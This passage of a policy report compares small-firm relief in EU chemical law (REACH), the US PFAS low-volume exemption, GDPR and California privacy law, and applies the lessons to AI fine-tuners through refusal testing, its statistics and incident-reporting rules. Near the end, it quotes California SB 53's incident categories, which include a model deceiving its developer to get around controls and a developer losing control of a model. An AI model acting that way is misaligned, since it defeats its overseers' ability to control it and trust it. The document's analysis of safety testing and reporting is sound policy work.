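Companies registered 21,551 substances over the three deadlines, fewer than the 30,000 officials had projected before REACH, according to the compliance firm 3E. CIRS Group thinks many companies dropped products after weighing the cost. The Food Packaging Forum reported that a European association of small businesses had repeatedly worried that some companies were not registering substances the law covered. The projection may also have been too high. The totals don't show how much each explanation contributed to the gap, so they can't be used to work out how many small producers REACH drove out of a market.

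### Complete dossiers with poor data

ECHA checks every new dossier for completeness, mainly by confirming that each required field contains something relevant. Most dossiers pass. By September 2018, it had rejected about 1% of the dossiers submitted for that year's deadline. In 2025, it received 13,978 new or updated dossiers and asked for missing information 639 times. It issued 151 refusals and 13,600 acceptances.

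A complete dossier can still contain a poor study or a weak justification for omitting one. ECHA looks for these faults in a separate compliance check, which takes much longer. By the end of 2025 it had checked 16,100 dossiers, 23.5% of the total, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA releases 2025 annual statistics on chemical evaluations*. ECHA concentrates on high tonnages and on substances it already has concerns about, so the lowest tonnage band, where companies submit the least data, also gets the least scrutiny.

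Joint submission makes checking more efficient because one correction to shared data applies to every company that relies on the data. In 2025, ECHA's 214 completed checks covered nearly 1,200 dossiers. But a bad study also affects all of those companies, much as a faulty predicate device can pass its faults on to later medical devices.

Companies that leave a joint submission seem less likely to comply. ECHA examined 13 dossiers from companies that had left and submitted their own data, and found almost all of them non-compliant. The sample is tiny and ECHA had picked these companies out, but the result is plausible because companies that leave to save money are likely to spend less on tests as well.

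### False claims to small-firm fees

Until now, companies have declared their own size when registering, and ECHA has checked some of them afterwards. The European Parliament's *2017 discharge* (2018), which summarizes an audit by the EU's Court of Auditors, says that more than half of the companies that had claimed to be SMEs had declared the wrong size.

This doesn't mean that over half of all small registrants were cheating. ECHA gave priority to companies with many registrations in high tonnage bands, which had the most money at stake and are less likely to be small. The auditors also blamed the EU's complicated definition of an SME, which can require a company to count the staff and turnover of its owners and partners. But they thought the discount gave companies a reason to understate their size.

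The penalties were modest and hard to collect. A company that couldn't prove its size had to pay the missing part of the fee and an administrative charge, which ranged from €2,000 to €20,000 according to H2 Compliance's *EU REACH registration*. ECHA lowered some charges in 2015 to match what the company had gained, according to its *Verification of fee reductions* (2015). At the end of 2017 companies still owed €4.7 million, including €3.2 million in overdue charges. ECHA had no power to enforce these debts and had to hire local law firms to pursue them.

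By 2025 ECHA had reduced the delay before it began a check to about a year, and it completed 408 checks. From 5 February 2027 it will check companies before they file. A company must apply at least two months before filing, with proof of its size, and a positive decision is valid for three years. ECHA may charge only the companies that fail. The Commission explained that checking after filing had taken a lot of work, particularly when a company's size had changed since its declaration.

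Lawmakers would face the same choice if an AI law included relief for small developers. Checking in advance suits a discount that companies claim once every few years. It would delay a fine-tuner who publishes a new model every month, unless one decision covered all their models, as it does for a company's registrations under ECHA's new system.

Nobody at ECHA checks the other number that determines a company's duties. National authorities are responsible for verifying tonnage.

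### The revision that the Commission dropped

The Commission had been promising to revise REACH since 2020. According to a 2026 document from the Council of the EU, the revision was meant to improve the compliance of dossiers, better identify the most hazardous substances and tighten control of imports, among other things. The Commission's internal reviewers rejected a first version in September 2025. On 27 April 2026, Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, told members of the European Parliament that no proposal would follow, as reported in National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

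The Commission now plans to simplify parts of REACH through committees of national experts, without reopening the law, and to strengthen enforcement. The German chemical industry association welcomed the decision, according to SCI's *EU REACH regulation*. In late August, major changes were still not expected soon, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026). The tonnage bands will therefore probably stay as they are, along with the gap in safety reports for low-volume carcinogens. Compute thresholds will probably be just as hard to change once an industry has adapted to them.

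### A letter of access for a base model

REACH lets companies share data only after they establish that they make the same substance. A fine-tuned model differs from its base model by design, so sharing test data for AI would require determining which results remain valid after fine-tuning.

Test results on refusals do not remain valid after fine-tuning, so a fine-tuner has to repeat that cheap test. Results on dangerous knowledge are more likely to remain valid, and they come from expensive tests that need experts. A right to rely on the upstream developer's tests would therefore save the most money on dangerous-knowledge tests, whose results are also the more reliable ones to reuse.

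A fine-tuner can rely on the upstream developer's test data only if that developer tested what information the model can provide with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. If a low score only reflects refusals, the fine-tuner can't use it to judge what the modified model might reveal.

Under REACH, a company can have the right to use a study without possessing the full report. The same arrangement would suit AI, because questions that test whether a model can help with a pathogen may be dangerous to publish. A fine-tuner could cite the result and a regulator could read the details, without showing the questions to thousands of people.

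The payment system transfers less well to AI. The most frequently registered substance at the 2018 deadline was ethanol, with 214 registrations. If that many fine-tuners shared a €150,000 expert test, each would owe about €700. A popular open-weight model may have 10,000 derivatives, which would reduce each share to €15. That is less than the cost of an invoice, and many of the people who owed it would be anonymous. It would be more sensible to skip the billing and publish the results free, much as REACH makes an exception for uneconomic refunds. Cost sharing is more realistic among companies that fine-tune a model under a commercial licence, because the upstream developer already has their names and bank details.

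Compulsory sharing also works only if somebody has done the tests. Under REACH, every registrant must supply data, so the lead registrant needs the studies anyway. Many base models are too small for any current law to require expert tests, so a fine-tuner's right to see the results would be worthless.

### America's low-volume exemption and PFAS

The US Toxic Substances Control Act normally requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical. The Act doesn't require a standard set of tests at any tonnage. A company that plans to make no more than 10,000 kilograms a year can apply for a low-volume exemption, which replaces the full review with a 30-day one. The EPA can refuse the exemption, and a company that gets it must keep to the uses and exposure controls described in its application.

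This is reasonable for an ordinary solvent. But the EPA also granted some 600 exemptions for PFAS, a large family of fluorine-based chemicals used in products such as non-stick coatings and firefighting foam. People call them "forever chemicals" because they hardly break down, and some are harmful at extremely low concentrations.

A calculation shows how little 10,000 kilograms means for such a substance. In 2024 the EPA set a limit of four nanograms per litre of drinking water for PFOA, one of the most studied PFAS. At that concentration, 10,000 kilograms would contaminate:

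10^16 nanograms ÷ 4 nanograms per litre = 2.5 × 10^15 litres

That is 2,500 cubic kilometres, about one and a half times the volume of Lake Ontario. The figure is an upper bound, because most of a year's production never reaches water and many other PFAS are probably less toxic than PFOA. But a company could make the same amount every year, and what escaped would accumulate. The limit also applies to each exemption separately, so 600 fully used exemptions would allow 6,000 tonnes a year.

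The EPA changed course in stages. In April 2021 it announced that it expected to deny new applications for PFAS. That summer it asked companies to voluntarily give up exemptions they already held. In December 2024 it issued a rule that made PFAS, a class of chemicals for which volume was a bad guide to risk, ineligible for the exemption. The cut-off for other chemicals stayed at 10,000 kilograms.

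### Low-compute models

The closest AI equivalent of PFAS is an open-weight model modified to remove its refusals. The modification takes almost no compute, and the model persists because nobody can recall the copies. A law that exempts modifications below a compute threshold therefore partly repeats the EPA's mistake.

The American exemption limits a chemical's volume, which at least caps how much of it can reach people. A compute exemption is weaker in this respect because it doesn't limit how widely a model spreads.

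The comparison also has limits that favour small developers. Before restricting the exemption, regulators had strong evidence that certain PFAS harmed people, whereas verifiable cases of serious harm from modified models are scarce. Most low-compute models are also weak. And an AI regulator can't exclude a dangerous class as neatly, because nobody can yet predict from a description of a fine-tune whether it will be safe, while chemists can recognise a PFAS from its structure before anyone makes it.

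It could still use signs that are visible before testing, as REACH does in its lowest band. Fine-tuners would be exempt unless they started from a base model on an official list of models with dangerous knowledge, trained on data about pathogens or cyberattacks, or deliberately removed refusals. Milder warning signs, such as a base model known to lose its refusals easily, would count only if the fine-tuner planned to publish the parameters, just as milder chemical hazards count only with dispersed uses. A fine-tuner could rebut the presumption of danger with a short test, as a chemical company can by providing data that show a suspected carcinogen is not one.

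The regulator would have to fund some tests itself, or the list would contain only models that somebody had already chosen to examine. It would also need to revise the list much more often than ECHA revises its inventory, because people keep finding better ways to draw dangerous abilities out of a model that is already public, while a chemical's properties stay the same.

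## Data protection: exemptions by headcount and duties by risk

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, reduces the burden on small firms in two ways. It exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping certain records, subject to several exceptions. Its heavier duties depend on how much harm a use of personal data could do, regardless of headcount, so they can apply to a firm of five people but not to one of 200.

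### An exemption that few firms can use

The record is an inventory of the ways an organisation uses personal data. For each use, it lists the purpose, the kinds of people and data involved, who receives the data, how long the organisation keeps the data and how it protects them. Regulators can ask to see the record.

An organisation with fewer than 250 employees need not keep this record, with three exceptions. According to Mondaq's *European Commission publishes proposals for simplification of the GDPR*, it must still keep the record if its processing (the law's word for almost anything done with personal data) is likely to create a risk to people's rights, is not occasional, or includes sensitive data such as health information or criminal convictions.

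A start-up with five employees whose app analyses the blood sugar readings of 40,000 people with diabetes has to keep records because it handles health data every day. A builder with 200 employees that holds only payroll files, sick notes and customers' addresses also has to keep records, though it seems to be the kind of firm the exemption was meant for. It pays its staff every month, which is not occasional, and sick notes are health data. It can leave out only rare, harmless uses of data, such as a one-off letter to neighbours about a road closure.

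EU regulators confirmed in 2018 that ordinary staff files count as regular processing, so almost any firm with an employee needs a record of its data processing. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, conceded in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 01/2025* (2025) that the exemption from this duty typically doesn't help even firms with one or a few employees once their processing is more than occasional.

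The mistake was to write an exception to the exemption that covers what nearly every firm does. An AI law could easily repeat it, for instance by exempting small fine-tuners unless their model "could be misused", which is true of any model that can write. Drafters can catch such errors with little effort by applying the text to a few typical firms before it is adopted.

### Duties that depend on risk

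An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk. In the assessment, it must describe the processing, explain why the processing is necessary, identify the dangers to people and set out measures to reduce them. The regulators' guidance lists nine warning signs, including sensitive data, large scale, vulnerable people and new technology, any two of which usually make an assessment necessary.

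A company must also appoint a data protection officer if its core activities involve large-scale processing of sensitive data or large-scale, systematic monitoring of people. The officer advises the company and monitors its compliance, and can be an outside consultant who serves several companies.

| Duty | Health-data start-up (5 staff) | Builder (200 staff) |
|---|---|---|
| Records under the 250-employee rule | For nearly everything | For payroll, sick leave and other regular work |
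| Records under the agreed reform | For the app's health data | None, unless a use is high-risk |
| Impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Data protection officer | Yes | No |
| Breach notification | Yes | Yes |

If the builder started tracking its workers' movements by satellite, it would probably need an impact assessment for the tracking but not for its payroll, because employees can't easily refuse to be tracked.

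The GDPR does not define "large scale", which makes its duties unclear in borderline cases. Its preamble says that a single doctor's patient files do not count. Data on 40,000 app users almost certainly does, but a start-up running a trial with 300 patients could reasonably doubt whether it needs a data protection officer. National regulators reduce the uncertainty about impact assessments by listing processing that requires one, and some also list processing that does not. A small firm can check such a list in minutes, which is much easier than judging its risk from general principles.

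### From 250 employees to 1,000

In May 2025 the European Commission proposed raising the limit for the record-keeping exemption to 750 employees and replacing its three conditions with one. A firm below the limit would need to keep records only of processing that is "likely to result in a high risk", the same test that triggers an impact assessment. The change was part of a package for small mid-caps. The European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small “mid-cap” companies* describes the aim as avoiding a "cliff-edge", where a company's obligations increase drastically once it passes the SME threshold.

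Most of the bargaining was about the headcount limit. The Commission told the regulators in early May that it would be 500, then proposed 750 two weeks later. By September the member states wanted 1,000, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States want to broaden definition of ‘small mid-caps’*. The regulators asked why 750 suited data protection in particular, given that the Commission had proposed the same figure for laws on very different subjects, including dumped imports and greenhouse gases.

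By the Commission's count, raising the limit to 750 employees would add only about 38,000 companies to the 26 million SMEs already below 250, an increase of 0.15%. The new condition, by contrast, determines whether those 26 million can use the exemption at all. The EDPB and EDPS similarly wrote that removing the old conditions might have more effect in practice than raising the limit.

They supported the reform in general but had several objections:

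- The Commission had not assessed how the change would affect people's fundamental rights.
- A firm still has to assess its risks to find out whether it is exempt, and a record is one of the best sources for that assessment.
- Records help firms answer people who ask what data it holds on them, choose security measures and understand what happens to data when they adopt AI tools.
- A limit based on headcount alone would also exempt companies with few employees but very high turnover.

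The last objection matters most for AI, because a laboratory with a few hundred employees can be worth billions. The agreed text in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026) does not seem to have followed the regulators' advice. It defines small mid-caps partly by turnover and assets, but its preamble extends the record-keeping exemption to "all enterprises and organisations with fewer than 1000 employees".

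Negotiators did accept other suggestions, so a firm with one high-risk use needs to record only that use, and public authorities get no exemption. Negotiators also added a safeguard that the Commission had not proposed, under which a company that must appoint a data protection officer because of its core activities must always keep records of those activities. The start-up would therefore still have to document its app, but no longer its payroll for five people. The builder would not have to document anything until it began tracking its workers.

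Parliament approved the regulation on 24 November 2026 by 572 votes to 44, with 42 abstentions, as Aise's *via libera del parlamento alle "piccole imprese a media capitalizzazione"* reported. At the end of November the Council still had to adopt it formally. The regulation will apply 20 days after publication, and the Commission must review the thresholds within five years.

The savings are uncertain. The Commission first estimated that the whole package would save €400 million a year and now estimates €380 million, according to První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026). The package also amends twenty product laws, so these totals don't separate out what a small firm saves on records. Many small firms will save little, because they have already written their records and must still meet every other GDPR duty.

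The reform also leaves the EU with two definitions of a small mid-cap, since the AI Omnibus uses a threshold of 750 employees. A company with 800 employees could get relief under data protection law but not under the AI Act. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reported that industry finds the EU's wider simplification drive too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far.

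### Revenue and volume in California

California's Consumer Privacy Act has no employee threshold. It applies to a for-profit business that meets any one of three tests:

- Its annual revenue exceeds $25 million, a figure the state adjusts for inflation and raised to $26.625 million in 2025.
- It buys, sells or shares the personal data of at least 100,000 residents or households a year.
- It earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

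These tests almost reverse the European result for the two example firms. If the builder has $60 million in revenue, the Act covers it, even though its data are mostly harmless. The start-up has 40,000 users, sells no data and earns little, so the Act does not cover it, even though a leak of its sensitive data could do real damage. Medical privacy laws may still apply to the start-up.

The volume test is useful because it measures how many people a firm could affect, but it can also cover firms that nobody meant to regulate. The original version set the threshold at 50,000 and counted devices as well as people, so a website that shared visitors' data with advertisers could reach it with 137 new visitors a day. In 2020, voters raised the threshold to 100,000 and removed devices from the count.

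Newer Californian rules require a yearly cybersecurity audit from a business above the revenue limit only if it also processes the data of 250,000 residents, or sensitive data on 50,000. The builder would need no audit. Firms with revenue above $100 million must submit their first audit confirmation by April 2028, those with $50 million to $100 million by April 2029, and the rest by April 2030. Staggered deadlines let auditors gain experience with large clients before small ones need them. A similar schedule might have shortened Europe's queue for medical device certificates.

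For published AI models, the nearest equivalent of volume is the number of downloads, which hosts already count. A download threshold would cover an anonymous account whose model has a million downloads, which a headcount or revenue threshold cannot do. But a model can reach the threshold only after release, so the measure suits later duties such as incident reporting better than testing before publication.

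### What the GDPR cost small firms

Economists have studied the GDPR more closely than any other law of its kind, and most have found that it hurt small or young firms. Under the GDPR, firms have to pay for lawyers, records and assessments, and they also lose the use of some data, which can reduce their income even if the paperwork is free. AI safety duties mostly impose compliance costs rather than loss of data, so these results should be applied to them with care.

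In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They attributed the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and found that new app releases fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Their model of the market implies that consumers lost about a third of the benefit they had gained from apps.

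The timing supports their explanation, but the store serves the whole world, so the study had no comparison group of apps that were clearly unaffected by the law. Google also removes apps for its own reasons. A developer may have withdrawn an app because compliance was too expensive or because the app made money from data it could no longer collect, and the study can't show how many developers had each reason.

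Investors also became more cautious. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after May 2018. Weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the American trend, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. The comparison with the United States makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after count for the EU alone. But the study covers only a few months, when it was unclear how regulators would apply the law, so some of the effect was probably due to uncertainty that later faded.

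*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared established companies in 61 countries according to how much their industries sold to the EU. Exposed firms lost 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales on average. The profit loss was almost twice as large for small technology companies, while large ones were relatively unaffected.

Compliance costs may explain why profits fell further than sales on average, but the gap could also arise without them. Suppose a firm sells €100 of goods, spends €90 and makes €10 of profit. If sales fall by 2% and it can't cut any costs, its profit drops to €8, a 20% fall, with no compliance spending. If it can cut its costs in line with sales, profit falls by only 2%, and extra spending of about €0.60 would explain the rest of the 8% fall.

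*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) came closest to measuring how firms use data, drawing on seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. European firms reduced the data they stored by 26% and their computing by 15% relative to similar American firms. The researchers estimate that the GDPR had the same effect as a 20% increase in the cost of data. That figure includes both the expense of handling data lawfully and the effect of restrictions on keeping it. Reducing the amount of personal data firms store was one of the law's aims.

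The evidence on market concentration is less settled. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded which outside technology suppliers 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the big ones, and market concentration rose by 17%. Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. The app study, by contrast, predicted a lasting loss. Both findings may be right, because a website can add a supplier back within a day, which isn't possible with an app that nobody built.

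In that study, websites dropped small suppliers partly because they could not easily judge which ones were safe to use, a problem that has little to do with paperwork. Customers could drop small fine-tuners for a similar reason if they became liable for the models they chose. A standard test report would then help a small developer more than an exemption, because it would give cautious customers something to check.

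Direct estimates of compliance cost are rarer. For California's privacy law, Berkeley Economic Advising and Research (2019) assumed initial costs in an impact assessment for the state's attorney general:

| Employees | Initial cost per firm |
|---|---|
| Under 20 | $50,000 |
| 20–100 | $100,000 |
| 100–500 | $450,000 |
| Over 500 | $2 million |

A firm with ten employees would pay $5,000 per employee, and one with 1,000 would pay $2,000 per employee. These figures are forecasts made before the law took effect, not measured spending. They still bear more directly on AI safety duties than the larger GDPR results, because they exclude the income firms lose when they can no longer use data. A legislator who cited the loss of a third of all apps as the likely effect of a testing rule would badly overstate that effect.

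### Codes, certificates and templates

The GDPR offers small firms help as well as exemptions. A trade association can write a code of conduct that explains how the law applies to its industry. A regulator approves the code, and a separate body monitors the firms that sign up. A firm can also have its processing certified. Those who draw up codes and certification schemes must consider the needs of small firms, and the 2026 reform extends this requirement to small mid-caps.

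Both tools have spread slowly. Regulators approved the first two EU-wide codes in 2021, three years after the GDPR took effect, and both cover cloud computing. Google, Microsoft and Oracle were among the early members of one. The first EU-wide certification seal followed in October 2022. A certificate lasts three years at most and doesn't reduce the holder's legal responsibility, so a small firm pays for an audit and remains liable for mistakes. Certification makes commercial sense mainly for a company whose customers demand proof of compliance.

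Codes also need an association with the money and patience to write one. Cloud providers have such associations. Fine-tuners mostly don't.

Templates avoid these problems because nobody has to approve or monitor their users. Several national regulators publish simplified record forms, and France's offers free software that guides a firm through an impact assessment. The EDPB has a guide for small businesses. Nobody seems to have measured how many firms use these tools or how good their records are. But a five-person company can manage a form that takes an afternoon, whereas it usually can't manage certification. For a fine-tuner, the equivalent would be a model card with a fixed space for the results of a refusal test.

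### Inspections and fines

Data protection regulators rarely investigate or fine small firms. According to the European Commission's second report on the GDPR, published in 2024, regulators had opened over 20,000 investigations on their own initiative and issued about 6,680 fines since 2018, or roughly 3,500 investigations and 1,200 fines a year. Even if every case had involved a different SME, an SME's yearly chance would have been about 1 in 7,000 of being investigated and 1 in 22,000 of being fined. The true chances are lower because many cases concern large companies or public bodies.

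The fines came to about €4.2 billion, or roughly €630,000 on average, but two penalties against Meta and Amazon account for almost half. Small firms usually pay far less. Spain's regulator, which issues more fines than any other, often fines shops and bars a few hundred or a few thousand euros, for instance over a security camera that films the street. The law sets no lower maximum for SMEs, so a missing record can in theory cost any firm up to €10 million, or 2% of turnover if that is higher.

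Fines alone give a small firm little reason to comply. If its chance of being fined in a given year is 1 in 22,000, a €10,000 fine has an expected annual cost of 45 cents. Complaints are a more realistic threat, since regulators receive over 100,000 a year and a single customer can start a case. Business customers also exert pressure, because the GDPR requires a company that hands personal data to a supplier to check that the supplier protects the data. The company may ask to see parts of the supplier's records.

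That pressure would affect the farm-software company, whose clients are businesses with something to lose, but not an individual who uploads an uncensored model for free.

### The 72-hour breach notice

Every organisation, whatever its size, must report a breach of personal data to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected. A breach can be a hacked server, a lost laptop or a payslip emailed to the wrong employee. In Ireland, about half of the breaches reported in 2024 were letters or emails sent to the wrong person.

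The rule suits small firms in one respect, because a firm can report what it knows and add the rest later. But the firm must notice the breach and then judge the risk within three days, possibly over a weekend and without a lawyer. It must also log every breach internally, even those it doesn't have to report.

Many breaches almost certainly go unreported. In a survey published in January 2020, the law firm DLA Piper counted 40,647 notifications in the Netherlands since May 2018 and 1,886 in Italy, which has more than three times as many people. Dutch organisations are unlikely to lose data about 75 times as often per head, as these figures would imply, so the gap combines under-reporting in Italy with some over-reporting in the Netherlands. Dutch firms had more practice, because the country had required breach notices since 2016, and some may report trivial incidents to be safe.

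Later totals show the same pattern. DLA Piper counted an average of 363 notifications a day across Europe in the year to January 2025, or about 132,000 in all. Even if SMEs had filed all of them, that would be only one for every 200 SMEs. In a 2025 UK government survey, 43% of businesses said they had noticed a cyber breach or attack in the previous year. Most of those were phishing emails that exposed no personal data, so comparing the two figures doesn't give a rate of under-reporting. Neither figure includes breaches that nobody noticed, which are probably most common in firms without technical staff.

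The Commission has proposed relaxing the breach-reporting rule. Firms would report only breaches likely to pose a high risk, have 96 hours instead of 72 to do so, and use one EU website that also accepts reports under cybersecurity law (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the changes are not yet law.

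The single website is the best part of the plan for small firms, because it saves them from working out which authority to tell. The extra day also helps. The benefit of reporting only high-risk breaches is less clear. It would spare firms many reports of misdirected emails, but regulators would see fewer of the minor failures that can reveal a fault in widely used software. Firms would also have to judge risk more finely under pressure, and a frightened firm has an obvious reason to decide that the risk was not high.

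## Testing and incident reporting that a small team can carry out

A ten-person company can find out within a few days whether fine-tuning has made its model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. The hard parts are choosing the test questions and knowing how far to trust the result. Reporting an incident takes even less time, if the company hears about it and knows whom to tell.

### Before-and-after testing

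The farm-software company could test its model in five steps:

1. Choose questions that match the base model's known risks, such as requests for help with explosives and poisons. Add harmless questions that sound dangerous, for example how to store ammonium nitrate safely, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
2. Set a tolerance before seeing any results, for instance that refusals may not fall by more than five percentage points.
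3. Put the same questions to both models with the same instructions, settings and judge. The new model must be the exact version the company will publish, since compressing it afterwards could change its answers.
4. Read the answers that changed. Some will be real help with something dangerous, while in others the model may only have declined in words that the automated judge didn't recognise. If the fall is real, repair the model and test it again with fresh questions.
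5. Publish both scores on the model card, with the number of questions and where they came from.

Narrow training sometimes causes broader misbehaviour that a refusal test can miss, so the company should also ask the model a few dozen open questions about subjects unrelated to the training and read the answers.

The test shows only whether the new model is worse than its base. If the base model answers 60% of dangerous requests, a version that answers 61% will pass. Small losses can also accumulate along a chain of fine-tunes. If five developers in a row each lower the refusal rate by four percentage points, all of them stay within a five-point tolerance, but the last model's refusal rate is 20 points below the original's. Each developer should therefore compare its model with the original model, much as the FDA compares a rebuilt device with the one its maker first sold.

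### Telling a real fall from chance

Suppose the base model refuses 190 of 200 dangerous requests (95%) and the fine-tuned version refuses 180 (90%). If we treat the two results as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.95 × 0.05/200 + 0.90 × 0.10/200) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval is 5 ± 1.96 × 2.6, which runs from a rise of 0.1 points to a fall of 10.1. The result is barely compatible with no change.

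But both models received the same 200 requests, so the company can learn more by looking at the requests where the outcome changed. If fine-tuning had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction. The table shows three ways refusals could fall from 190 to 180.

| Refused before, answered now | Answered before, refused now | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
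|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 15 | 5 | 4% |
| 20 | 10 | 10% |

The first two rows show a statistically significant fall at the usual 5% level, but the third does not. A developer who records only the two percentages can't tell these cases apart.

With separate samples, the number of requests needed for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90% is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05² ≈ 430 for each model

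With 200 requests, the chance is only about one in two. Matching the answers request by request reduces the number needed to about 310 if the changes split three to one, as in the second row.

A law should require the developer to show that any fall in the refusal rate for dangerous requests is smaller than a set tolerance. Letting a developer pass because a fall could be due to chance would reward small tests. With 20 requests, refusals could drop from 19 to 16, and a standard test would still give a 34% probability of a gap that large arising by chance. If both models have a true refusal rate of 95%, about 235 requests give an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of more than five points. Ruling out a fall of more than two points takes nearly 1,500. A five-point tolerance is therefore realistic for a small team, although it allows a model that answered 5% of dangerous requests to answer nearly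 10%.

### What a fine-tuner needs from others

A fine-tuner who has the base model's parameters can measure its refusals without help. They still benefit from knowing which topics the upstream developer meant the model to refuse, which test questions the developer used, and what score the developer considered acceptable.

Some of this information already exists in documents that fine-tuners may never see. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, helps providers show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for providers of models with systemic risk to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The report lists the topics the model should refuse, describes the tests and gives the results. Providers have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic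 risks.

The code's transparency chapter gives companies that build on a model a more direct route. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a provider should normally give them the necessary documentation within 14 days. But the standard form mostly covers topics such as architecture, training data and energy use. The commitment also excludes open-source models without systemic risk, the models small teams most often modify.

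Tests of dangerous knowledge are a bigger obstacle. Under the code, evaluators should have qualifications such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field, as well as access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code gives 20 working days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Some questions about weapons are classified, so evaluators without clearance have to use substitutes. A small team can't do this work alone at a reasonable cost, so it will have to rely on tests by the upstream developer or a public body.

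### Free tools and public testing bodies

Most of the software for the simpler tests is free. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, publishes Inspect, an open-source program that sends questions to a model, scores the answers and keeps a log. It works with downloaded models as well as commercial services.

A companion collection contains ready-made tests. StrongREJECT has 313 harmful requests, about the number that the matched comparison above needs. XSTest includes 250 safe questions that sound dangerous. WMDP has multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking that roughly measure dangerous knowledge. A programmer still has to set up the tests, and the published questions may not suit the developer's field.

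A fine-tuner can also train a model on the public questions, deliberately or by accident, and the model may then score well without being safer. A public body could keep a second set of questions secret and run it on a sample of published models. The UK institute concentrates on the leading models and does not offer routine testing to every small company, so somebody would have to pay for such a service.

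Small developers can also use a free template to write a safety framework under the EU code. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, released it into the public domain with sample wording and blank sections. The template can save a start-up some drafting, but the start-up must still decide which risks it will accept.

### What the EU code offers smaller signatories

The European Commission says the code's safety chapter matters only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". A fine-tuner would normally need it only after using more than a third of the compute used to train a model with systemic risk. But a start-up with fewer than 250 employees could fall under it by training an efficient model with more than 10^25 operations.

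Samwald and colleagues give SMEs and small mid-caps several concessions:

- They can put less detail in the model report, as far as their size and capacity require.
- One board member can oversee the risk work instead of a committee.
- The board can review the work periodically, where a larger company would have an internal audit function.
- They can ask the AI Office for help in arranging outside evaluations.

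These concessions mostly reduce paperwork and management. The tests must still meet the same standard, which is right for safety. The AI Office "may" help but is not required to, and a start-up without biologists might have preferred a guarantee.

Another provision reduces testing for companies of any size by letting a provider treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model under three conditions. First, the provider foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. Second, the new model scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of the relevant abilities, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. Third, the provider knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

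A model that qualifies needs no outside evaluation for that risk, and its provider doesn't have to give independent researchers free access to study it. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider can also skip updating its report every six months. The conditions for qualifying are close to before-and-after testing, but a fine-tuned model that had stopped refusing harmful requests would probably fail the third condition even if its benchmark scores were unchanged.

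The provision helps large laboratories more than fine-tuners. A provider can use another company's model as the reference only if the provider has all the information needed for a full risk assessment. The parameters alone are not enough, and few upstream developers share the rest. The code also accepts models released before July 2025 as references even if they never went through its full assessment, provided there is no reason to think their risks are unacceptable. This resembles the FDA's use of older devices as predicates, and it could pass on old faults in the same way. One useful safeguard is that a provider whose reference model loses its status has six months to find another or complete the full assessment.

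### Which incidents count

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive of AI laws, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain causes such as help with a weapon
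- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The federal FRONTIER Act uses similar categories, but the summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists theft of parameters and loss of control without requiring an injury. A trigger that doesn't require injury is better for a warning system, because an authority can act on a theft before anyone gets hurt.

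The EU code covers more ordinary harm, including a single death, serious damage to someone's health and breaches of fundamental rights. Its deadlines run from the moment the provider learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | Initial report within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of parameters | 5 days |
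| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

None of these rules would require the farm-software company to report that a farmer fell seriously ill after mixing two products on its model's advice. The California and federal definitions exclude the incident, and both laws apply only to frontier developers. The EU code would count it as serious harm to health, but the code covers only providers of models with systemic risk. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but the company's advice tool probably isn't high-risk.

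### Deadlines and protection

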